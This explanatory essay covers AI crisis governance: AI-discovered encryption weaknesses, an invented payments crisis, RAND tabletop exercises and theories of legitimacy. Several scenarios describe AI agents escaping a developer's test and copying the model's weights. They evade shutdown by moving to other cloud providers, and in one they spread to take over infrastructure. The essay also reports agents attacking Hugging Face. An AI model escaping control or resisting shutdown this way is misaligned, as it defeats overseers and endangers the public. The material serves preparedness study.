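Two weeks later, companies and officials had to decide together how to tell the public about dangerous weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption used on the internet. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December.

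They believed they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The remedy is to move to "post-quantum" methods, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect the official American standards for them.

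| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began private talks with the government about their unexpectedly fast progress |
| 1 October | The NSA announced new measures to move national security systems to post-quantum encryption, citing the threat from quantum computers |
| 30 November | Anthropic published a different discovery, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards |
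| 2 December | The NSA called for an immediate speed-up and mentioned discoveries by AI companies; three federal offices denied an "immediate and widespread threat"; eight technology companies supported the upgrade |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement, and Clayton issued his own |

The October entry comes from NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026), and the date of Anthropic's paper comes from MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

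VandeHei reports that the administration also asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all the companies did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request that would let small, tightly defined teams continue in close coordination with the NSA. The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about the reported pause, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

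The companies' joint statement doesn't mention such a request. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like polite disagreement. The companies also write in the present tense about testing their models' cryptographic abilities. AFP took this to mean the tests were continuing, though the wording would also be accurate if only the small teams were still at work.

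The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check how quickly they reported the weaknesses. If the talks that began in the summer already covered these weaknesses, at least ten weeks passed before the public warning.

Part of that delay is easier to defend than OpenAI's delay over the Medicare portal, which officials could take offline. Nobody can replace the whole internet's encryption in a day, so publishing the method would have helped attackers long before it helped defenders. A bare warning to hurry would have revealed much less and had some value, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, as the NSA said in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.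 Nobody can protect that data retroactively. It isn't clear who wanted to wait. The companies say they stressed the need to move quickly, but VandeHei reports that the NSA then published its warning sooner than they had expected.

The announcements were confusing. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the new encryption, and on Wednesday the NSA urged everyone to install that encryption quickly. Both messages were sound. Independent cryptographers said that Anthropic's attack was far from practical, and one of them, Christopher Peikert, noted that it did not improve on known attacks against the official standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. But few people could tell that the two announcements concerned different discoveries. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the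 danger, and cryptocurrency prices plunged, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. The companies did not explain that the discoveries were unrelated until Saturday.

The White House promoted the companies' statement that day. Clayton wrote that the companies must act responsibly, as they had promised in the accord. This response was better coordinated, but a joint statement on Monday might have prevented much of the confusion.

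The organisations that will do most of the work had no visible part in these decisions. The NSA wrote its detailed instructions for owners of national security systems, such as military networks. Hospitals and water companies face the same problem with smaller budgets. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their systems in the first half of 2027. Federal agencies have until 2030, and when many smaller organisations upgrade will depend on their suppliers.

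VandeHei calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking", and he is probably right about the handling of technical details. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The arrangement gives the government capacity that most of its agencies lack, but a developer outside the talks can't know what standard its next model has to meet.

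### An invented payments crisis

The encryption talks lasted for months and involved a handful of organisations that already knew each other. An attack by AI agents would leave much less time, and some of the people who had to cooperate would be strangers.

Suppose that payments begin to fail in Germany and Britain at 9 am Frankfurt time on a Friday. Several thousand AI agents have used stolen passwords to enter the systems of a company that passes payment instructions between employers, shops and banks. They cancel some payments and send others twice. In the United States, where it is still night, errors are also appearing in the payroll files for Friday morning. The agents run on computers rented from two American cloud providers, and nobody knows who started them.

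| | Who can act | Who may give orders | Who must act | Who speaks to the public | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The payment company, the banks, the first cloud provider | Managers, over their own systems | The payment company warns the banks and the provider; the banks alert their supervisors | Each bank, on which services work | Nobody knows about the second provider |
| First day | Both providers; the developer, once it recognises its model | Courts and regulators, mostly within one country | The developer identifies the model; the providers close the accounts | The three governments, with one agreed text | Nobody has the job of timing a shutdown across borders |
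| First week | Banks, employers, charities | Financial regulators | The banks correct accounts; the developer helps to search for copies | Employers and local groups, using the banks' facts | Nobody has a list of the people in hardship |
| First month | Outside investigators, the developer | Legislatures, courts, regulators | All the firms share evidence; the developer pays for the harm | The investigators | No investigator can demand evidence in all three countries |

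In the first hour, the payment company learns of the problem when customers start calling. Its engineers can cut the affected connection, which stops the false instructions but also the genuine ones. They should cut it without waiting for a coordinator, as Hugging Face did when it contained the July attack on its own. If the company has followed RAND's advice, an executive on call has the authority to make this decision and knows what will stop working.

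The company's logs show that the agents are connecting from the first cloud provider. A phone call and a sample of the traffic should be enough for the provider to suspend the suspicious accounts for 72 hours, because a suspension is easy to reverse. The banks tell customers which cards still work and where they can get cash. They should also say that they don't yet know whether this is a crime, a runaway test or a software fault.

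By noon the suspensions have made matters worse in Britain. The agents have detected the closed accounts and are renting more computers from the second provider, whose staff know nothing about the attack. Each provider can close accounts on its own, but to stop the agents, both have to do it at the same minute, and someone has to set that time for them.

CISA is the obvious choice because both providers are American. Clayton's task force might want the same job, and the providers shouldn't have to work out which office to obey. CISA could talk to its British counterpart through the Five Eyes, but it would need another way to reach Germany, which isn't a member. Officials in London and Berlin might also resent waiting for an American agency while shops in their countries are closing. One solution is to let CISA propose a time and give the other two governments an hour to object. If they can't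 agree by then, the providers go ahead. If a provider refused, the government would have to go to court.

The developer joins late because the attack began at midnight in California. Its night staff recognise the model that afternoon, Frankfurt time, in a sample the payment company has sent to several developers. The agents escaped from one of the developer's tests and copied the model's weights onto rented computers, so the developer can't switch them off. But it can tell both providers exactly which file to search for. This warning is more useful than any help its engineers could give, and the developer should send it without waiting for its lawyers to finish the press release.

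The search finds some of the agents hiding in an account they hijacked from a hospital group, which uses it to book appointments. If the second provider closes the account, the hospitals lose their bookings. The provider could instead block the account's connections to everyone except the hospitals while their staff print the next day's list. It can do either, but the hospitals know what their patients can do without, so somebody has to call them before the deadline.

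At 11 pm both providers close the accounts. The three governments publish the same short text, which tells people what failed, how to get cash and when to expect the next update. It also warns that criminals are already phoning customers and pretending to be their bank. The developer announces its own role the same evening, in a statement that the governments have checked for contradictions but can't block. If they could block it, an embarrassed official could delay the admission for reasons unrelated to safety.

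In the first week, the emergency changes from a technical problem into one of missing wages. About 400,000 people have not been paid, and others have been paid twice. The banks need days to correct the accounts, and a family with no savings may need food before then. Large employers can advance wages, but small ones may not have the cash. A foundation could guarantee loans to them faster than a government could set up a scheme. Unions and local charities can identify unpaid workers because those workers will come to them for help.

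Financial regulators can tell the banks to correct wage and benefit payments before business invoices. But no regulator has a list of everyone in difficulty, since each bank sees only its own customers. A fraudster could claim help from several charities. The charities could accept a small amount of fraud in the first days and ask for proof only for larger payments, which would do less harm than making everybody wait.

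On Wednesday a third, much smaller cloud provider finds a copy of the model on its machines. Nobody had invited it to Friday's calls. It has four security staff and no contact at the developer, so it had to work from a news report. The developer now sends engineers to help and gives a description of the file to every provider that the three governments can identify.

A month later, payments are back to normal and the disagreements are about blame and money. Victims can sue the developer, but those in Germany and Britain may have to wait years for an American company to pay. The developer wants to resume its tests. Its engineers say the new controls would have stopped the escape. An outside team should replay the incident to check. The American government can ask for a replay, but no agency clearly has the power to require one.

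The three countries' AI safety institutes could investigate together, as Chatham House suggests, and publish a joint account of the cause. This would be harder to dismiss than three separate accounts, particularly in Germany and Britain, where people might suspect the Americans of protecting an American company. The institutes would still depend on the developer and the cloud providers for most of their evidence, and each could demand only what its own country's law allows.

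Some of the emergency measures also need an end date. A few innocent customers of the second provider are still locked out of their accounts, and the provider has no appeals desk for suspensions it made at a government's request. The governments should either take responsibility for those suspensions or ask the provider to lift them. The staff who improvised the shutdown that Friday night could write down how they did it, including the telephone numbers they used, before they change jobs.

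## What simulated crises show

No country has yet had a crisis like the invented payments crisis, so the only way to watch officials handle one is to simulate it. In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers in a made-up emergency and discuss what they would do. The UK government's *Exercising Good Practice Guidance* separates this format from stress tests and from live-play exercises, in which people carry out parts of the response. A tabletop exercise lets a bank's managers talk through the first day of an attack in an afternoon, without the risk of releasing a hostile agent into the bank's own payment system to see whether staff would cope.

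RAND runs a series of these exercises about AI. By October 2025, according to RAND's Girven, its team had run nine scenarios 52 times over a year, using more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

### How a "Day After" exercise runs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers dispute the definition. RAND's team expects the American government to make most of its AGI policy in response to particular crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. The exercises let people practise responding to such crises.

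*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. In many runs they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Each player speaks for a department but doesn't have to imitate whoever runs it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology much as they are on the day of the exercise.

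The meeting goes like this:

1. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, using invented intelligence and news reports, and answers their questions.
2. The players discuss what they want to achieve, consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and agree on advice for the president.
3. The crisis moves on, usually for the worse. The expert briefs the players again, and they revise their advice.
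4. The players look back at their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", which means working backwards from the crisis to what somebody could have done to prevent it.

A notetaker records the questions the decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the "playbooks" (ready-made plans) they thought someone should write. The notes also include needs that the players implied but didn't state. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and publish a summary. They don't score how well each group did.

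### Robot Insurgency

In this scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. It hits robots, drones, driverless vehicles and the control systems of water and power plants, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

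RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI agent that had escaped control, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first days could have ruined the response the players later needed.

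Players in all four runs therefore asked for a faster way to trace such attacks. The exercise's design partly produced that finding, because RAND withheld the culprit's identity and then asked the players about it. The more informative finding is that the possible responses conflicted, which led the players to look for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

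The players needed a great deal from private companies:

- people who could study the agents quickly, most of whom work for AI developers;
- information from the owners and operators of the affected networks, which the government can't monitor for itself;
- help from manufacturers to switch off the most dangerous machines without switching off all of them.

Participants doubted that the government could organise such a shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most exposed, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the robots might also have come from foreign manufacturers. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to contact anyone.

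The players could not find out whether the companies would have helped, because they were all acting as officials and had no company to ask. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities that the players wanted, and none is a legal power to make a company comply. The players may have assumed that companies would cooperate, or that the president could already compel them, though it is doubtful that the laws described earlier give the president that power.

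Players in two of the groups also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought the danger justified asking civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that the agents might control. Others replied that a frightened crowd could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group settled the question, but both wanted a communication plan ready in advance.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was far less destructive than the crisis simulated in Robot Insurgency, but it raised the same problem of attribution. Players in the exercise learn the source from an official briefing after a week, whereas in July it was identified only after two companies compared what they knew. A more realistic version of the exercise would divide the evidence among several companies and let players discover that no single company had enough to identify the source.

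### What other officials needed from companies

Officials advised a fictional government in three other sets of exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an American company that claims to have built AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

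| Exercises | Crisis | What the players needed from companies | Could they get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots, six runs | China starts a $200 billion AGI programme; an American company says it already has AGI | Proof of the claim, and an established way to work with AI developers | They lacked an independent way to check the claim |
| Robot Insurgency, four runs | AI agents attack machines and infrastructure | Experts, network data, help with shutdowns | Untested, because nobody played a company |
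| Viral Uplift, ten runs with 119 participants | A virus designed with AI escapes by accident | Partnerships for medical supplies and detecting threats | Only if someone had built the partnerships earlier |
| European exercises, three sessions with 15 to 20 senior officials each | Criminals use a popular AI model for cyberattacks | An honest account of the model's risks; limits on its use | They got what the developer chose to share |

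The European exercises bear most directly on how far a government can rely on a company. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Players acted as Cabinet ministers in a national government that had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional model. When criminals began using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, the ministers had no reliable way to assess the model themselves. They had to rely on the developer's assessment, which might be biased, and the developer could decide how much to tell them.

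The government had funded the company but still lacked the information it needed. Shamir and colleagues suggest using grants and government purchases as leverage, which makes sense if the conditions are in the contract from the start. Once the attacks had begun, threatening to withdraw the money would have damaged the government's own investment. Ministers would also have had to admit that they had backed the wrong company, or at least failed to supervise it. A developer would know that ministers had these reasons to delay.

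The players also lost time because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and debated whether they were in one instead of responding. They disagreed over whether to share what they knew only with close allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries.

In the second turn, another developer's open-weight model appeared with the same abilities as FlowGPT and few safeguards. Any influence the government had gained over FlowGPT's developer did not extend to the new model. The players had more reason to protect likely targets, but they didn't know which public systems were most exposed. They concluded that specific, practical instructions for those most at risk would be more useful than a general warning.

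It is hard to say how much of the ministers' dependence came from the scenario. Its designers chose a state-funded developer, and a government with a stronger testing institute might have been less dependent. But the July attack, which was not an exercise, supports the finding, since outside investigators depended on OpenAI's records in much the same way.

A company can also exploit officials' ignorance. In Two Moonshots, the company that says it has AGI asks Washington for immediate support. Predd and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. This is dangerous because the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the players most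 inclined to believe its claim would also remove the checks that might expose the exaggeration. President Roosevelt faced similar pressure over U.S. Steel's purchase in 1907.

In Viral Uplift, the AI developer can do much less to stop the harm, since shutting down the model that helped to design a virus does not stop the virus. Players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made an old one worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people trying to misuse them. Restrictions would slow useful science and cost companies money. According to Shenk and colleagues, the players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026) adds that players thought containing the AI capabilities involved was probably infeasible, and wanted more medical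 countermeasures and partnerships with business. The companies that matter most in such a crisis are therefore likely to be drug makers and laboratories, which may have no regular contact with AI developers.

### Putting companies in the room

Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes a series of RAND exercises that reversed the roles, with players acting as leaders of businesses and civil-society organisations who dealt with problems arising from AI. Each group tends to treat the absent one as more helpful or more decisive than it would be, so changing the roles changes what an exercise can reveal.

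If only officials play through the invented attack on the water companies, the player acting as homeland security secretary might say that somebody should ask the cloud provider to close the suspicious account, and the discussion would move on. If only business leaders play, the one acting as the provider's lawyer might ask who will pay if the account turns out to belong to a hospital, and whether she may warn rival providers without breaking antitrust law. RAND's notetaker would record a need for a shutdown plan from the first group and a need for legal protection from the second. RAND would have to put both groups in the same room to find out whether they could agree within an hour.

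Cibralic and colleagues drew partly on RAND's exercises for their three roles. They call it a clear finding that business and civil society are well placed to manage AI risks, and think that private action could sometimes make up for gaps in what governments do. The exercises alone only weakly support this, because a player can agree that a company should employ a risk team without having to persuade its board to pay for one.

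In Intelligence Rising, a game that began in 2018, some players run countries such as the United States and China, while others run AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. All of them try to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. An independent party conducted structured questioning of three of the game's lead facilitators about what they had seen in 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, from September 2020 to July 2024.

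In the simulations, races between players made the world less stable. Governments and companies often struggled to reconcile their interests, even though they needed each other. Players reached international agreements in many games, but the agreements were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a lead in AI is of little use if a rival can steal it. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game dramatically.

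These patterns suggest that a government can't count on companies to help it merely because they are based in its territory. But the game is weak evidence about how real companies would behave. Players who start with the goal of building powerful AI will probably race for it, much as people playing Monopoly buy property. The facilitators were also describing games they ran themselves, and they may have best remembered the most dramatic behaviour. Because the game follows a long competition, it is more relevant to whether rivals would agree on a slowdown than to what a cloud provider would do in the first hour of an attack.

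### How much the exercises can prove

RAND invited people to its exercises whose careers or interests connected them to AI or national security, so the players were not a random sample of the people who would handle a real crisis. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts filled the other 33. In the third run, only one of the 12 players came from government.

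This could bias the results in either direction. AI analysts may spot a runaway agent sooner than a Treasury secretary who has never considered the possibility. But a real secretary would also have lawyers, secret intelligence and a department's staff, and might find the right person at a cloud provider with one phone call. The European sessions each included 15 to 20 senior officials, who are closer to the people who would decide in a real crisis, but they still had to play ministers.

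The number of runs matters too. If only half of all possible groups would raise a particular need, four groups would still all raise it about 6% of the time by chance (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). With ten groups, that falls to about 0.1%. Agreement among all four groups is therefore suggestive, while agreement among ten would be strong evidence about groups of that kind. Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes that the groups were independent when they all heard much the same briefing. RAND also adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups didn't face identical tests.

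The designers of a simulated crisis decide how bad it is. Smith and colleagues write that they deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI. Many of their players thought it might be almost impossible to respond to a rogue agent, because the scenario had already let the agents spread around the world. Their conclusion is reasonable for that scenario but is not evidence that real agents will spread so far. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy, Longview, Jaan Tallinn and other donors, several of whom have long been concerned about this danger. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Even without such influence, funding could shift the choice of which crises to study towards the ones that worry donors.

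Players also have nothing to lose. Some Robot Insurgency players discussed using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area, against the agents. This is easy to suggest when no hospital will lose its equipment. Company leaders might find it just as easy to promise engineers, data and a quick shutdown if they won't have to explain the cost to shareholders. The real disputes described earlier, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, put contracts, reputations and money at risk, and players in a two-hour discussion can only talk about those.

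Exercises are good at revealing gaps in preparation. If several experienced officials can't say who keeps the list of vulnerable power stations, or how to reach the companies that make the robots, the same gap probably exists outside the exercise. One session may be enough to find it, and someone can check the next day by looking for the list. But the session can't show how often such a crisis will happen, or whether having the list would save lives. Girven similarly describes the aim of the exercises as preparedness, not prediction.

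RAND could learn more by changing one thing at a time. It is considering future runs in which players can trace the attack quickly, to see how much that helps. For a fair test, it would need to assign groups at random to play with or without the tracing tool, and have judges who don't know which groups had it rate the advice. With ten groups on each side, a large difference would suggest that the tool improves decisions, at least in that scenario. A live-play exercise could then test how companies respond. Someone could call a real cloud provider at 3 am about a harmless test account and time how long the account stays open.

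Even when an exercise identifies a serious weakness, the government may not fix it. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic with more than 900 participants. The organisers concluded that the country's plans were inadequate for a severe pandemic, but the government had completed fewer than half of their recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. Exercise Alice, a smaller simulation earlier that year, involved a coronavirus. Its participants asked for a plan that compared quarantine with letting people monitor their own symptoms, but officials still had to improvise much of their quarantine policy in 2020.

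## Legitimacy: when private emergency decisions deserve acceptance

A firm that cuts off a service in an emergency, or chooses which customers to reconnect first, needs cooperation from people who never agreed to its plan. Tabletop exercises can miss this problem because players can agree to shut down a model without facing anyone who would lose by it. Chatham House concludes from three past crises that leaders can decide quickly when others recognise their authority as legitimate, and that responses fragment or stall when others contest it. But people sometimes accept decisions they shouldn't, so a firm needs both their compliance and good reasons for them to comply.

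### Legal, effective, popular and legitimate decisions

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. An opinion poll can measure the belief but can't show that it is correct.

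The town without water shows how legitimacy differs from legality, effectiveness and popularity. The county director's ration list was legal, but residents had little reason to accept it after the cover-up. Suppose the brewery's owner had instead delivered water wherever he liked, and nobody had fallen ill. His choice would have been effective, and it might have been popular if he had favoured the largest neighbourhood. But the people he skipped would have had no way to object and no reason to expect him to choose as well next time.

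Buchanan and Keohane argue that an international institution is not legitimate merely because states created it by the proper legal procedure, as some lawyers think, because many of those states abuse their own citizens and therefore have no legitimacy to pass on. Similarly, a contract with an abusive government can make a company's emergency role legal, but it gives the people living under that government no reason to accept the company's decisions.

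### Results, participation and process

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, asks what leads people to comply with a policy that harms their interests when they could easily get away with disobeying. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), he describes two kinds of justification that modern democracies use. Input legitimacy comes from responding to what the governed want, for example through elections. Output legitimacy comes from solving their common problems effectively. Scharpf thinks neither can fully replace the other.

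He also argues that a policy needs more justification the more it harms people's important interests. During the WannaCry attack of 2017, an independent researcher stopped the malicious software from spreading by buying a domain name. He had no authorisation, but the purchase harmed no one, so he hardly needed a mandate. A cloud provider that closes a hospital group's account to stop an attack needs a much better justification.

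Firms have almost no input legitimacy with the general public, because the public doesn't elect their managers. Central bankers are also unelected experts, but Scharpf notes that a central bank usually works under legislation that sets its purposes and means, and that a legislature can reverse its choices or end its independence. A developer that writes its own emergency plan has no such mandate, and voters can't revoke the plan.

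The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added the quality of the process, which she calls throughput legitimacy, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) she lists five criteria: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to the people affected. A good process can't make up for bad results. For example, a developer could follow its incident checklist perfectly and still switch off the wrong system. But a corrupt or biased process can discredit good results. The European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracts, and Schmidt thinks the scandal obscured what the Commission had achieved.

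Emergencies usually weaken both participation and process, because leaders decide quickly and explain later. Schmidt (2024), in *Power and Legitimacy During Emergency Politics*, examines how European governments handled this during COVID-19. She uses standards from the Council of Europe and the United Nations, under which emergency measures need a basis in law, clear time limits and legislative oversight. The measures must also go no further than necessary, and people must be able to challenge them and obtain a remedy. She finds that most governments successfully argued that good results made up for the temporary loss of participation and scrutiny.

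Experts can lead under these standards. In Sweden, public health experts made and defended the policy under existing laws, while in Denmark politicians did so and imposed much stricter rules. Schmidt judges that both countries were open about their actions. She is much more critical of Hungary and Poland, whose governments used the crisis for political purposes, for example by limiting press freedom. Much of her evidence comes from leaders' own speeches and press conferences, so it is better for understanding how governments won acceptance than for judging whether they deserved it.

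### Standards for institutions without voters

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standards for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which makes rules for countries but has no electorate of its own. They propose three main criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides something valuable that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better.
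- Integrity: its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the better it meets them. The criteria aren't strictly necessary. For example, an institution that lacked integrity could still be legitimate if it protected basic rights and the alternatives were worse.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane would also have it justify its controversial decisions in public and give critics time to respond. Accountability requires a standard, information about whether the institution has met it, and somebody able to impose a penalty. The institution must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but that accountability did little for the people its loans affected. An AI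 developer that promptly reports every incident to its investors could similarly fail to be accountable to the people those incidents affect.

The standards are difficult to apply directly to companies. States create global institutions together, and Buchanan and Keohane presume that such an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states. Companies are founded without asking states for that consent, and their owners profit from their decisions. In *Governance and Legitimacy* (2007), Keohane tentatively extends the standards to partnerships between governments and private organisations. A firm that acts alone in an emergency is a harder case, and it seems reasonable to hold it to standards at least as demanding.

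### From capacity to authority

A firm might claim more than the right to give advice. It could argue as follows:

1. In an emergency, somebody must make a quick decision for everyone, because people who act separately will get in each other's way.
2. The firm that built the failing system knows most about it.
3. People will therefore do better by obeying the firm than by relying on their own judgement or on a less expert official.
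4. Instructions bind people who will do better by obeying them.

The firm's decisions therefore bind people outside it. In the invented payments crisis, for example, two cloud providers had to close the agents' accounts at the same minute. By this argument, the developer could have set the time, and both providers would have had a duty to comply.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the argument its best support. His "service conception" of authority addresses what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, a question he revisited in *The Problem of Authority*. His main test, the normal justification thesis, holds that an authority is legitimate for people who will do better by following it than by deciding for themselves what to do, as Hershovitz (2003) summarizes it in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*.

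Expertise can meet this test. A patient who knows no medicine will usually choose a better drug by following a doctor's orders. The ability to coordinate people can meet it too. Drivers all need to keep to the same side of the road, but it hardly matters which, so whoever can settle the matter has a claim to obedience even without special knowledge. The developer in the payments crisis could claim both advantages.

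Hershovitz also explains how Raz distinguishes an order from a request. A person weighs a request against all the other reasons for and against acting, whereas a legitimate order replaces some of those reasons. If the developer had authority over the shutdown, a provider's manager could not reopen the question at 10.59 pm because a large customer had complained. Such authority makes coordination possible, but a firm claims a great deal when it says that its decisions bind others.

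Even Raz's theory gives the firm less authority than it wants, because authority depends on the person and the subject. A doctor may have authority over a patient's choice of medicine, but not over another doctor's choice of medicine or the patient's choice of job. Likewise, a developer could have authority over which file the cloud providers should search for, but not over which hospital appointments to cancel, since the hospitals know more about their patients.

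Raz added a second condition, that authority should not extend to matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly (Placani 2021, *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*). He also accepted that the two conditions don't always suffice. According to a summary of *The Problem of Authority*, a common criticism is that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or membership of the same community. *The Role of Authority* objects more generally that being able to play a role isn't enough to give anyone authority.

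### Testing the argument

A firm may know more than anyone else about its system and still judge badly what to do about it. Hershovitz gives the example of a sick doctor who may know slightly more about his illness than a colleague does, but would do better to follow the colleague's orders because he is too involved to judge his own case fairly. A developer deciding whether its best-selling model must go offline is in a similar position. When OpenAI received an alert in June 2026, two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, its staff knew more about the test than any outsider, yet they advised that the test could continue. That may have been an honest mistake, but a firm's interest in continuing makes such mistakes more likely, and outsiders can't easily tell them from biased decisions.

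The prospect of being ruined by a disaster gives a firm strong reason to guard against harm that the public would notice and trace to it, but less reason to guard against small risks to many people or harm that investigators might blame on somebody else.

The people who are supposed to obey must also be able to recognise the expertise. Placani emphasises that, on Raz's view, they need reliable grounds for believing an authority is legitimate, and she doubts they can always get them. A water company that receives an urgent instruction from a developer can't test the developer's model before it has to act, and the instruction might even come from the attacker posing as the developer.

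People obey firefighters they have never met because public bodies trained and equipped them before the fire. A public institute could do something similar for AI by testing a developer's emergency team each year and giving water companies a way to verify the team's calls. Where nobody has done this, outsiders can use a cruder test from Buchanan and Keohane. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an institution is competent, but they can tell if it persistently withholds the information they would need to find out, and that alone is grounds for presuming it illegitimate.

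The claim that people will do better by obeying doesn't specify who gains and who loses. Suppose that suspending a model for a week would save bank customers $500 million and cost freight drivers $20 million in wages. The suspension is worthwhile overall, but the drivers had no say in it. Raz's theory doesn't limit people's reasons to self-interest, so the drivers may have a moral reason to accept some loss to prevent a much larger one. They have much less reason to bear the whole loss when the firm responsible, or the customers it protects, could repay them with 4% of what the suspension saves. Compensation therefore affects whether the drivers have good reason to accept the decision.

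The urgency that justifies private action also fades. In the first hour, a developer may be the only organisation that understands the problem. After two weeks, officials and independent experts have had time to study it, so they no longer need to rely on the developer's judgement. But if the firm decides when the emergency is over, it can keep its power after the justification has gone. OpenAI kept the decision to resume training for itself after its September 2026 pause. Some private decisions never lapse, like the steel takeover that Morgan's side arranged during the Panic of 1907. Someone other than the firm should therefore decide whether its emergency measures continue.

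A much narrower version of the argument holds. A firm's instructions can deserve obedience for a short time, on a technical matter that it demonstrably understands, when no competent public official is available. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for a similar mistake, which is to assume that an institution has a duty to solve a problem merely because it is the only one able to. Their view conflicts with Dunfee's duty to rescue, though he added further conditions.

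### If only public bodies may decide

A strict democrat would reject even this narrow form of private authority, because emergency decisions determine who suffers losses, and everyone at risk should have an equal voice in choosing who makes them. On this view, firms should give advice and carry out lawful orders, but leave every decision that affects outsiders to public bodies. Scharpf partly supports this view, finding that elected institutions are dominant in every kind of constitutional democracy.

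A ban on private decisions works badly when the government is absent. In the WannaCry attack, some British hospital organisations shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. Under a ban, they would have had to wait, and the researcher who registered the domain name might have had to wait too. A private cloud provider that suspends a customer to stop an attack is a stronger example, because public bodies ran the hospitals and the researcher gave no orders. The suspension harms an outsider, but waiting for an official could be much worse.

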